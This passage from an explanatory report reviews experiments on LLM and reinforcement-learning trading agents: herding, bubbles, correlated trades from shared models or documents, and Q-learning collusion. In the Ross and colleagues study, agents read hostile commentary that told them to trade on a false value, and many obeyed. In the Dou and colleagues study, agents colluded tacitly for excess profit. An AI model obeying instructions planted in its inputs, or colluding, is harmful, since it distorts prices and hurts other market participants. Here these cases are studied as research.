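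The mispricing trait may have failed simply because the agents could not tell which shares were mispriced. They received accounting figures such as debt and cash flow, but no estimate of what any share was worth. Li and colleagues measured mispricing as the gap between a share's return over the next 20 days and a prediction based on a similar company, and no agent could have known that return in advance. An agent in a real market would face much the same difficulty. This matters because the misalignment term ends chartist majorities in Franke and Westerhoff's model.

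Loss aversion, the only trait that worked in every case, makes agents keep their current strategies. It would slow switching without drawing agents towards the majority.

Li and colleagues used historical prices, which the agents' orders could not move. This helps to isolate the majority's direct influence, because a crowd of chartists couldn't create a trend that made chartism profitable. But it also means the experiment can't show whether switching would make a market more volatile.

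### Copying trades when copying would pay

An agent that doesn't copy strategies might still copy trades. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this at the US Federal Reserve in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009, but replaced the 32 finance professionals from London with language models.

The experiment uses an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Eight traders act one at a time, each with a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal suggests the asset is worth 100, and a blue one suggests it is worth 0. Traders see all the earlier trades and, before learning the colour of their signal, state what they would do for each colour. A trader who would buy in either case is ignoring their own signal. This is herding if most earlier trades were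 purchases and contrarian trading if most were sales.

In one of the two main versions, the market maker learns as much from each trade as the traders do, so the price already reflects what earlier trades reveal, and it always pays to follow your own signal. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has private information, and adjusts the price too slowly. After several purchases, the asset can be a bargain even for someone with a blue signal, so herding pays.

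| Choice | Humans, accurate price | AI, accurate price | Humans, slow price | AI, slow price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one colour, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herds | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trades against the majority | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Other, including not trading | 20.9% | 0.1% | 20.4% | 0% |

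The AI figures are averages over four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. The split of human choices between herding and contrarian trading is an estimate from a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026).

The AI agents never herded, although herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of their decisions in the slow-price version. The professionals herded in only about one decision in twenty, so the difference in herding was small. The two groups differed much more in how consistently they used their own signals.

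The agents' written reasoning suggests why they didn't herd. In one case, earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that with a blue signal the asset was worth 30, so it would sell. That calculation leaves out the earlier trades. In this version, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same number, so these five trades raise the odds from even to about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal cuts them to 4.9 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 83. Buying at 62 was the better choice with either signal.

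The same omission explains the contrarian trades. An agent that considers only its own signal never values the asset above 70 or below 30. Once the price rises above 70, it sells regardless of its signal, which pushes against the trend. A market of such agents would not herd easily, but only because they overlook the information in other people's trades. A more capable model would probably use that information, and might herd more when herding is profitable.

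Hansen and Lee also tried to produce herding. Whenever herding was the best choice, they told the agents in the prompt that it was optimal to follow the herd regardless of the signal. The agents then herded in 47% of their decisions in the slow-price version, ranging from 75% for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 to zero for Nova Pro.

Hansen and Lee describe this as guiding agents to maximise profit, but the prompt gave them the answer. A general instruction to seek profit was not enough to make these models herd. In another variation, agents told to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits behaved much like those in the original experiment, and so did agents told to act like a human driven partly by greed and fear.

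Firms could still have a reason to build agents that herd. In the slow-price version, expected profit per decision averaged 15.0 for agents with the extra line and 3.8 for those without it. A firm that refined its agents by rewarding profit might end up with herding agents even if nobody intended it.

Hansen and Lee simulated how such agents would affect prices over 100 rounds of trading in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Ordinary AI agents brought the price to the asset's true value faster than humans did. Herding agents usually did so even sooner, but their rare failures were much worse, because in a few runs the early signals were wrong and later traders followed them. The final price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the runs with herding agents, but it was off by 99.99 in the worst run.

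### Following the price instead of other traders

Even agents that can't see one another's trades may respond to them through the price. Researchers can test this in a laboratory market that often produces bubbles among people. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash, which earns 5% interest per period, and four shares, which pay an average dividend of 0.7. At the end, the organisers buy back every share for 14. Since 0.7/0.05 is also 14, a share's fundamental value is 14 in every period, and any trader can work this out.

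Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran this market for 30 periods with 20 copies of one language model at a time, and compared the results with 19 human markets. The average human price was typically about 21 units away from fundamental value. (This figure and the gaps below are square roots of the reported mean squared errors.) The gap was only 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, with a gap of 4.2, while GPT-3.5's price rose steadily without crashing, with a gap of 5.1. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below fundamental value before its price recovered.

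Henning and colleagues also ran a mixed market with four agents from each of six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of the three runs. In the third, a bubble formed, but it was smaller than those people usually produce. They concluded that LLM agents are generally too rational to stand in for humans in such experiments.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used almost the same market, with 20 periods and 14 models, and found more human-like behaviour. The prompt stated that the shares were always worth exactly 14. Even so, prices on average rose above 14 and later came back, and the agents expected recent trends to continue. For each percentage point that the price had risen in the latest period, they predicted a further rise of 0.4 to 0.6 points over the next ten periods.

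These agents behaved like chartists, and their orders in turn affected the price. When bids exceeded offers in one period, the price tended to rise in the next, which is consistent with the first premise. The agents saw past prices and trading volumes but not one another's orders, so together they could amplify a rise without directly imitating one another.

Ouyang and Sui tested this further by changing the prompts for every agent in the market. With the original prompt, their measure of the market's level, apparently the average price, was 17.0. Encouraging agents to chase momentum raised it to 22.3, and discouraging them from extrapolating lowered it to 14.7. Encouraging them to herd left it almost unchanged at 17.1, unsurprisingly, since they had no other traders to watch. This result also shows that the bubbles didn't depend on imitation.

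The agents' notes contain some evidence of strategy switching. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the notes for 20 kinds of reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's score for momentum trading was 0.18 higher when the price was above fundamental value than when it was not. Herding scores rose by no more than 0.014. Each agent was compared with itself, so the results reflect changes in agents' reasoning and not just differences between models.

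If overpricing caused this shift, it would be the opposite of Franke and Westerhoff's assumption that mispricing draws traders towards fundamentalism. But the shift may instead have caused the overpricing, because momentum trading also pushes the price up. Something else must have brought prices back down, most likely the guaranteed payment of 14 at the end, which ordinary shares don't have. The agents' tendency to sell shares that had gained in value may have helped too, but holding a gain raised the chance that an agent was a net seller by at most five percentage points.

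### Agents that keep to their instructions

In all these experiments, agents could change their approach. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) instead gave each agent a fixed role, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker, in a simulated market with an order book. The agents reacted to prices and dividends but kept to their roles, even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concluded that language models try to follow their instructions accurately and don't inherently maximise profit.

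This is a problem for the third premise, because a momentum trader that never changes strategy can't join a fundamentalist majority. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment did reconsider their styles every ten days, but because the researchers had programmed them to. In Franke and Westerhoff's model, the rate at which human traders reconsider has to be assumed or estimated, whereas a firm can choose the rate for its AI agent and could set it to zero.

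The people who instruct the agents could still switch strategies. A firm whose momentum agents keep losing money will probably rewrite their prompts, and it may well choose the strategy that its competitors seem to be using. Herding would then occur among the people who instruct the agents, and Franke and Westerhoff's model might describe them better than it describes the agents. A change of prompt could also switch many agents at once. If one firm controlled a tenth of the fundamentalist agents in a market and rewrote their prompt to make them chartists, all of them would change strategy overnight, even if none had done so before.

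### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is due to which language model the traders used. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the price typically differed from fundamental value by 10.7 with Llama 3.1, but by only 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 and less than 0.1 with DeepSeek V3. Conclusions about AI traders in general would be misleading if they were based on only one version of Llama.

But the choice of AI model can't be the whole explanation, because Henning and colleagues tested two of the models that Ouyang and Sui used and got different results. The typical gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.7 in Henning and colleagues' markets and 4.3 in Ouyang and Sui's. For GPT-4o, it was 0.9 and 5.3. The economic rules were nearly identical, so the difference probably came from the wording of the prompts, the length of the markets or chance. Hansen and Lee mention a similar experiment by Muntoni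 in which AI agents kept prices steadier than humans did, but the result depended on the prompt and on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the models' answers.

Prompts seem to matter most when they are specific. Telling agents to act as greedy and fearful humans, or as professional traders, made little difference to Hansen and Lee's results, but telling them that following the herd was optimal had a large effect on most models. Ouyang and Sui's instruction to chase trends also had a large effect. Li and colleagues' herding trait, which described a general tendency, had at most a modest effect.

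The task also affects how agents behave. Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal of known accuracy, so they could simply calculate that a 70% chance of 100 is worth 70. Most of the models made only that calculation. In the bubble experiments, agents had no private signal and had to forecast prices up to ten periods ahead from a table of recent prices, which makes extrapolating a trend more natural. A real trading agent would do both kinds of work, since it has its own research and a price chart.

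The experiments also differed in what agents could see of one another. Ouyang and Sui's agents had nobody to copy, so their experiment can't show that agents refuse to. Hansen and Lee's agents saw every trade, and Li and colleagues' agents saw how popular each style was and how much it had earned, yet neither group showed much tendency to imitate. Agents can't directly imitate traders they can't see, but seeing other traders wasn't enough to make these models imitate them.

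All five trading experiments used models released by about the middle of 2025. Later models might be less prone to bubbles, because they reason more carefully about fundamental value. Ouyang and Sui cite work by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning effort reduced speculation without eliminating it. But later models might also herd more, if they learn to extract information from others' trades.

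### When agents can see what their peers do

Agents did herd without being told to in one variation of Hansen and Lee's experiment, which made red the good signal and green the bad one. In the slow-price version, they then herded in about 9% of their decisions, because of Llama 3. One Llama agent was willing to buy at 99 despite a bad signal, citing the rising price and the earlier purchases. At that price, it could gain 1 or lose 99.

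This is weak evidence of imitation, because Llama 3 also seemed to treat green as good news despite its instructions. In the first round of one session, with no earlier trades to copy, one of its agents bought on a green signal. Some of the apparent herding may therefore have been a bias towards buying.

Neither Hansen and Lee nor Li and colleagues let agents read one another's reasoning. Competing firms would also keep their agents' reasoning secret, and a rival usually sees only an anonymous order or a change in price.

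Agents that work for the same firm could see much more. Suppose a fund runs 50 trading agents that share a log of their trades and the reasons for them. One agent starts following a trend in the water company's shares and records a profit. These experiments can't show whether the others would copy it, but if they did, all 50 could be following the trend by the afternoon. To everyone else in the market, the fund would look like a single large trader that had switched strategies. Its managers could prevent this by keeping the agents' logs separate, but agents at different firms could still act alike if they run the same model.

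## How AI agents act alike without imitating one another

Two funds can sell at the same moment without ever having seen each other's trades. Their agents may run on the same language model, or on different models with similar training. They may read the same news, retrieve the same documents or work from the same copied prompt. The model's provider can also release an update that changes every agent using it. Each of these can produce a common response, which Franke and Westerhoff's model can represent with its herding term set to zero.

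Without herding, the mix of traders in the fitted model varies much less. Traders settle at about 58% chartists when the price is at fundamental value, and at 37% when it is 20% too high. Daily volatility then varies only between about 1.1% and 0.8%. Common responses could add variation at three points:

| Route | What changes in the model |
| --- | --- |
| Same base model, similar training or copied prompts | Errors within a group become correlated, so the group's noise survives in a large market |
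| Shared news or documents | One random shock enters the orders of both groups on the same day |
| A provider's update | The majority index jumps |

The first route produces the correlation that the fourth premise requires. The second route matters because Franke and Westerhoff treat the two groups' noise as independent. If a shared shock always pushed both groups in the same direction, daily volatility in an evenly split market would rise from 1.00% to 1.32%.

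As an example of the third, suppose that 10% of the traders in the water company's shares are chartists and another 40% are fundamentalist AI agents running on the same model. If an update turns those agents into chartists, the proportion of chartists rises from 10% to 50% overnight, and daily volatility rises from 0.73% to 1.00%. Under the fitted herding rule, with the price held at fundamental value, the same rise in the proportion of chartists would take about 110 trading days.

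### Copies of one model

In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets of 15 agents running on three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The agents couldn't see one another's reasoning. When a company announced that it was issuing new shares, agents placed only buy orders in markets where they all ran on Mistral, and only sell orders where they all ran on Qwen. When five agents ran on each model, all orders were on the same side in only four of 30 runs. So the same news can lead to one-sided buying or one-sided selling, depending on which model most agents use.

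Copies of the same model may act alike even when doing so hurts their results. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play a minority game, in which the less popular side wins. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on a smaller Gemini model, Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents. Groups of two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and groups of six did worse, as you would expect if they crowded onto the same side. Giving each agent a private random number, which it could have used to choose differently from the other copies, didn't restore the advantage, because few choices followed the number. This was a small pilot with one pair of models.

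A single headline may be enough to make AI agents trade alike without imitating one another. Wang and Saxena showed three language models an unsourced report that a company was under investigation. Two sold every time, and the third, GPT-5.6 Luna, sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. In the simulated market, the headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents that followed the responses measured for DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and to all runs with 300.

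Prompts probably spread with software. TradingAgents, a free program that gives language models the roles of a trading firm's staff, had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. Everyone who installs it unchanged gets the same prompts and the same default model, GPT-6 Sol. But stars don't show how many people trade with it, and the released code can't place orders by itself. Using a different prompt may not change an agent's behavior much. When Wang and Saxena replaced their plain prompt with one in which a risk manager urged caution, DeepSeek and Luna still sold on most bad headlines.

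A firm may also depend on one model without appearing to. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a trading system in which managers from four model families passed research to helper agents. One model, GPT-5.5, handled about 60% of the helpers' recorded turns.

### Different models that agree

Agents can act alike even when they use different models. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, the calls were all Buy in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

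That figure probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Models that nearly always issue Buy calls are bound to be right and wrong together. The comparison also leaves out days when one of them made no call. Over the whole period, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, compared with 1.8% of Claude's. A constant preference for buying would push prices up rather than make them swing.

*Algorithmic monoculture* is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Chong and colleagues cite Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 result that a group can do worse when its members share an algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them. Suppose three funds use different models, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time. If all three switch to a single model that is right 62% of the time, each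 fund gains two percentage points and has no reason to switch back, but the majority is now right only 62% of the time.

Raghavan has since argued against assuming that monoculture is harmful, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan reject a quick analogy with farming, where a single crop is vulnerable to a single disease. They also doubt that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. However, their cases come from fields such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. Mistakes in markets add up because two funds that sell by mistake push down the same price, whereas one lender's mistake about an applicant doesn't enlarge another lender's.

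### More capable models, more similar trades

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agreement between trading models. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They had each model answer each scenario five times and averaged its answers. They then fitted a straight line relating each model's orders to the gap, and kept the *residual*, the part of each order that the line didn't explain.

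Suppose the water company's shares trade at £100 and are worth £120. If a model's line predicts an order for 20 shares and the model orders 15, its residual is −5. If a second model also orders less than its own line predicts in the same scenarios, the two models' residuals are correlated.

Among the 21 pairs of the seven models, residuals were more correlated in pairs with higher average capability. Ross and colleagues measured capability with general tests rather than financial ones, and the relationship was strong both for an exam in knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001) and for a ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers (p = 0.001). Having the same provider made no significant difference. About half of the residual variance was common to the models, so by the variance formula even a very large number of them would be about as noisy as two independent traders. Ross and colleagues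 suggest that overlapping training data, or tuning towards answers people prefer, could explain the convergence, but they didn't test this.

The p-values are too low because the 21 pairs aren't independent. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can create a trend. In the paper's list of capability scores, Llama 3.2 3B is lowest on both measures. If its trades resembled no other model's, its six pairs would have low capability and low correlation, even if capability made no difference among the other models.

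The finding about providers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, but write that seven took part. Whichever seven they were, only three pairs shared a provider. That is too few to establish their conclusion that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated trading.

The residuals also include responses to volatility and analysts' views, which varied across the scenarios, because the fitted line accounts only for the gap between price and value. Two models that sensibly buy less in a volatile market will have correlated residuals, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that residuals can reflect good reasoning. Averaging five answers also makes the correlation look higher than it would between the agents' individual orders, because it removes much of the randomness.

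A much larger comparison had a similar result. Ross and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models and found about 60% agreement on incorrect answers. According to Zhang, the correlation was highest among larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different providers. However, these were errors on test questions rather than in trades.

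### When agents know the value, and when they doubt it

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share, with a market maker, noise traders who placed random orders, and agents running on one model at a time. The share's value was 100 for the first third of the 100 rounds, 120 for the second and 90 for the last. The agents saw a noisy estimate of that value. Each condition had five runs.

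The *tracking error*, the average distance between price and value, fell steadily as agents replaced noise traders. With agents alone, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable model, had the largest error because it traded most cautiously for a given gap between price and value. The agents' agreement helped because their shared estimate of value was roughly right. But it is easy to improve on random orders, and Ross and colleagues gave the agents the estimate, which real fundamentalists have to work out for themselves.

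Next, every agent read eight pieces of market commentary each round. The commentary was generic and mixed in one condition, while in the other all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high and included instructions to trade on a lower one. Under this hostile commentary, tracking error rose with the agents' share of the market. Ross and colleagues report that with agents alone it reached five to seven times the level with noise traders alone. Every order pushed the price towards value under the mixed commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under the hostile commentary.

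The reported multiple is hard to reconcile with the design. If the price starts at 100, random orders leave it there on average, so the noise-only market should have a tracking error of at least 10. Agents who accepted the commentary would hold the price 20 to 30% below value, giving an error of about 20 to 30, only two to three times the noise-only level. Either the agents drove the price far below the estimate they were told to use, or the multiple compares the hostile commentary with the mixed commentary, which the paper also calls a baseline. In either case, the agents made the market worse.

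The experiment also partly tests obedience, since the commentary told agents which estimate to trade on, and it had only three runs per condition. False news doesn't always affect different models in the same way. Wang and Saxena replayed a 2013 tweet from a news agency's hacked account and a 2023 fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek sold in 99% of its decisions and Gemini in at least 90%, but Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. A mix of models would have limited the selling on those two hoaxes.

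Agents can also act alike because they start with the same holdings. In Ross and colleagues' market they all did, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar moments whichever model they used, and mixing models wouldn't prevent this.

### Shared documents

Many agents search a collection of documents before they decide, and add what they find to the prompt. Song (2026), in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, tested what happens when agents find the same documents, by varying only how much their documents overlapped. The agents traded cryptocurrency minute by minute in backtests, which replay past prices. They all had the same market data and cautious risk rules, and they couldn't communicate.

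As the overlap increased from none to complete, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. In a large market, that would reduce the effective number of independent traders from 25 to about two. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, while average profits did not consistently improve. Although the paper's title uses the word "herding", no agent could see what another was doing, so the agents were responding alike rather than imitating one another.

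Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence that shared documents can synchronise agents. The agents may simply copy what they read. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts.

The wording of a shared document can also change which agents trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay presented the same layoffs either as bare facts or with an explanation of the likely consequences and other traders' reactions. With the explanation, the share of Mistral agents that traded rose from 14% to 75%, and total orders went from a net 54 sales to a net 55 purchases. In a larger test with six new events, they added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to identical facts. This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one model to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different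 wording. A press release could therefore change the mix of active traders for a day even if no firm changed its model.

### When a provider updates its model

An update to a shared model could make many agents switch strategy at once. Chishti (2026) points out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers change hosted models without announcing a new version, and that overall test scores can miss a decline in a particular area. A fund could keep the same prompt and named model for a year and still end up with an agent that trades differently.

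The differences between models suggest how much an update might matter. In Wang and Saxena's tests without a headline, Luna ignored price changes, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. A sell order that lowered the price by 2.6% in a market with 400 Luna agents lowered it by 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents. If an update changed a model's behaviour from Luna's pattern to DeepSeek's, the same order would lower the price more than twice as much after the update.

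Updates can also make a market calmer or have little effect. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, prices stayed much closer to value with Llama 3.3 than with Llama 3.1. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 behaved almost identically in one set of strategic games, and advises designers not to assume that behaviour will stay the same or that it will change. None of these experiments involved an update in a live market.

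If an update changes the mix of trading strategies, the change could last longer among AI agents than among people. In Franke and Westerhoff's model without herding, half of the change would disappear in six or seven trading days as traders reconsidered their strategies. AI agents that stick to their instructions would keep their new strategies until someone changed the model or the prompt.

### When the shared model goes offline

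ChatGPT outages provide some evidence from real markets, because they briefly remove a model that many investors share. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared US share trading during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. Trading volume among retail investors (individuals trading for themselves) fell 5.6%, and volatility fell 9%. The part of volatility common to the whole market fell 27.5%, while the part specific to single firms fell 12.1%. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling tended to reverse within days, which suggests overreaction. These investors were people consulting a chatbot, but they shared a model much as agents would.

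The evidence is weaker than the sample of 1.6 million observations suggests. Market-wide volatility at any moment is the same for every stock, so that result is based on only 21 episodes. The data also don't show who used ChatGPT or what they asked. A 27.5% fall seems large for such a small drop in retail trading, and Singapore Management University reports that another study of outages found a marked decline in trading only after about 30 minutes. The paper itself cites contrary evidence from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, during which investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile.

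### When agreement steadies a market

Agents who agree on a wrong value keep the price away from the accurate one. Agreement on an accurate value brings the price closer to it, but can still destabilise a market if the agents' combined orders are too large. When Wang and Saxena cut a share's value by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value, because each seller sold its whole position at once.

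The price rule that Ross and colleagues used is like Franke and Westerhoff's, but with prices instead of log prices, and it shows where the limit lies. Gemini's orders were about 1.5 shares for each unit of mispricing. Suppose all the traders in the water company's shares behave like this, and a dividend cut lowers the value from £100 to £95:

| Impact factor | After one round | After two | After three |
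| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | £96.25 | £95.31 | £95.08 |
| 1.0 | £92.50 | £96.25 | £94.38 |
| 1.5 | £88.75 | £102.81 | £85.23 |

The agents are right about the value in all three markets. The price settles quickly in the deepest market and overshoots before settling in the second. In the thinnest, the swings grow until the agents run out of cash or shares. Swings grow whenever the impact factor times the order per pound of mispricing is more than 2. If market makers pulled back, the same agents could go from steadying the price to destabilising it.

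Neither Ross and colleagues nor Song showed that common responses produce fat tails. Ross and colleagues measured volatility and tracking error over 100 rounds, and the two jumps in value they scheduled would dominate any measure of extreme returns. Volatility rose with the agents' share even under mixed commentary. The price was more accurate in that case than with noise traders alone, so some of the extra volatility was probably the price following the value. Song's backtests replayed past prices, which the agents' orders couldn't affect.

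Fat tails would require the overlap to vary over time. If agents read the same documents on the 20% of days when a single story dominates the news, and different documents on the other 80%, Song's correlations would give a large market with normally distributed orders a kurtosis of about 8. An experiment could test this by varying the overlap from day to day in a market where the agents' orders move the price. Evidence from real trading will take longer to get, since *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that measures how closely live trading agents' positions move together.

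## AI agents that learn, plan or collude

The second premise is that traders are either fundamentalists or chartists, and that chartists are the noisier group. Traders can switch between these two strategies, but the strategies are fixed. Franke and Westerhoff's chartists respond to the latest return with the same coefficient, 2.263, throughout the 27 years, however much money the strategy has lost.

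This is a form of *bounded rationality*, in which people rely on simple rules because their information and ability to calculate are limited. Traders in the model don't know the price equation, and they never consider how their own orders will move the price or what the other group will do tomorrow.

A learning agent can use value and trend together, for instance by buying less of a cheap share while the price is still falling, and it can change the weight it gives each as the market changes. It may also learn how other traders respond to prices and profit from those responses. This applies mostly to reinforcement-learning agents, since LLM agents often keep to the trading style in their prompt.

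Most of the relevant experiments use *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. In the simplest version, it updates one entry after every action:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payoff

Suppose the learning rate, α, is 0.1, and the agent's estimate for selling after a 3% fall is £100. If it sells and loses £50, the estimate drops to £85. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on. If selling after falls keeps making money, the agent becomes a chartist even though nobody programmed it to be one.

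Such an agent still has no view of the whole market, and may not even model other traders. So it differs from the traders in Franke and Westerhoff's model in that its rules can change, not in how much it understands.

### Collusion without communication

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several Q-learning speculators traded a series of short-lived assets. The speculators had information about each asset's value and traded alongside a market maker, noise traders, and investors who ignored news but bought more when the price was low. The speculators learned to earn more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate.

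Speculators can make more money by buying fewer shares. Suppose two speculators learn that the water company's shares, now at £100, will be worth £110 tomorrow. Each share they buy raises the price by a penny, and both pay the final price.

| What the speculators do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compete | 333 | £106.67 | £1,111 |
| Hold back together | 250 | £105.00 | £1,250 |
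| One cheats | 375 and 250 | £106.25 | £1,406 and £938 |

A speculator who cheats earns an extra £156 once. But the other speculator can detect the cheating from the price, which ends at £106.25 instead of £105. If the other speculator then competes for two rounds, the cheat loses £278 compared with continued restraint. Economists call this way of punishing cheating a *price-trigger strategy*.

Dou and colleagues explain how agents with no concept of punishment come to punish one another. Early in training, large orders earn a lot because the other agents are acting at random. They become less profitable once all the agents place them. Through occasional experiments, the agents then learn that small orders earn more after rounds in which the price has moved only moderately. Small orders keep the next price move moderate too, so the agents continue to place them. After a large price move,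 the agents still estimate that large orders will earn the most, and they all return to competing for a while.

This works only if prices reveal what others did. If noise traders moved the price by several pounds each round, nobody could detect a cheat from a difference of £1.25. Yet the agents also earned collusive profits in very noisy markets, because of a flaw in how they learn. Large orders have more variable payoffs. After a few unlucky results, an agent stops placing them, so it never discovers that its estimate of their payoff is too low. The agent does correct an estimate that is too high, because it keeps using that action. Over time, the agents give up aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) includes a chart of the results, which shows collusion at low and high noise levels but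 not in between.

Collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative. In Franke and Westerhoff's model, this resembles a fall in φ, which sets how strongly fundamentalists respond to a mispricing. Halving φ would double the time an all-fundamentalist market takes to close half of a gap between price and value, from about 350 trading days to 700. But smaller orders from fundamentalists wouldn't make daily price moves larger. Collusion is therefore stronger evidence against the model's assumption that coefficients are fixed than it is evidence that AI agents cause volatility.

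Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper itself rules out any agreement or intent. The objection is fair and matters in law, because competition authorities look for evidence of communication or intent. It doesn't affect the finding that the agents earned more than competing traders would.

It is less clear how far the result extends to real markets. All the speculators used the same algorithm with identical settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. Goldstein argues that laboratory results for AI agents are quite credible because, unlike people, the agents can't tell a laboratory from a real market. But a simulated market can keep the same rules and competitors for as long as the agents need to learn, while a real one may change before they have finished.

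### When learning makes agents too cautious

The flaw that raised agents' profits in noisy markets can also lose them money. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published in May 2026, compared Q-learning and LLM agents in a game about withdrawals from a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose whether to redeem their share for 1 or stay invested. The payoff from staying depends on the strength of the fund's investments, θ (theta), and on how many others redeem, because the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out.

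If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else redeems but only 0.79 when the other 29 do, so it is best to stay if the others stay and to redeem if they redeem. This holds for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above it, staying is.

The Q-learning agents went through 25 separate training runs of 500,000 rounds each. The LLM agents were copies of DeepSeek's R1 model with no special training. Anand and colleagues gave them identical prompts, set the model's randomness to its minimum, and ran each case three times.

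| Condition | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors know θ, and the return is certain | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between 0.5 and 0.77, unanimous elsewhere |
| The fund may default, with the same average return | Redeem much too often, even above 0.77 | Almost no change |
| Each investor has a slightly different estimate of θ | Redeem somewhat too often if the estimates are imprecise | Close to the theoretical prediction |

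In the default condition, staying paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before the cost of redemptions. If θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying is worth 1.6 on average. The learning rate was 0.1, so five defaults in a row would cut an agent's estimate of that value from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The agent would then redeem, and would learn that staying is better only if it experimented again. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on any stove again. The chance of five defaults in a row from any given starting point is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds.

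The LLM agents split for a different reason. They calculated the break-even number of redemptions accurately (13.6 on average when θ was 0.55, against an exact answer of 13.3), but they disagreed about what the other investors would do. Those that expected everyone to choose the best joint outcome stayed, and the rest redeemed. So copies of one model with the same prompt don't always act alike, at least when the right choice depends on a guess about others. Giving the agents slightly different private estimates of θ made their reasoning more similar, because every agent then expected the others to redeem below some cutoff.

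The experiment tested only one language model and one of the simplest learning algorithms, which is too little to support the description of LLMs in Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) as "the safer choice" if the main goal is financial stability. With private estimates, DeepSeek's reasoning also explicitly described the task as a standard problem from game theory, and an unfamiliar crisis might not have a textbook solution. The game has no share price, so it can't show how much either kind of agent would move one.

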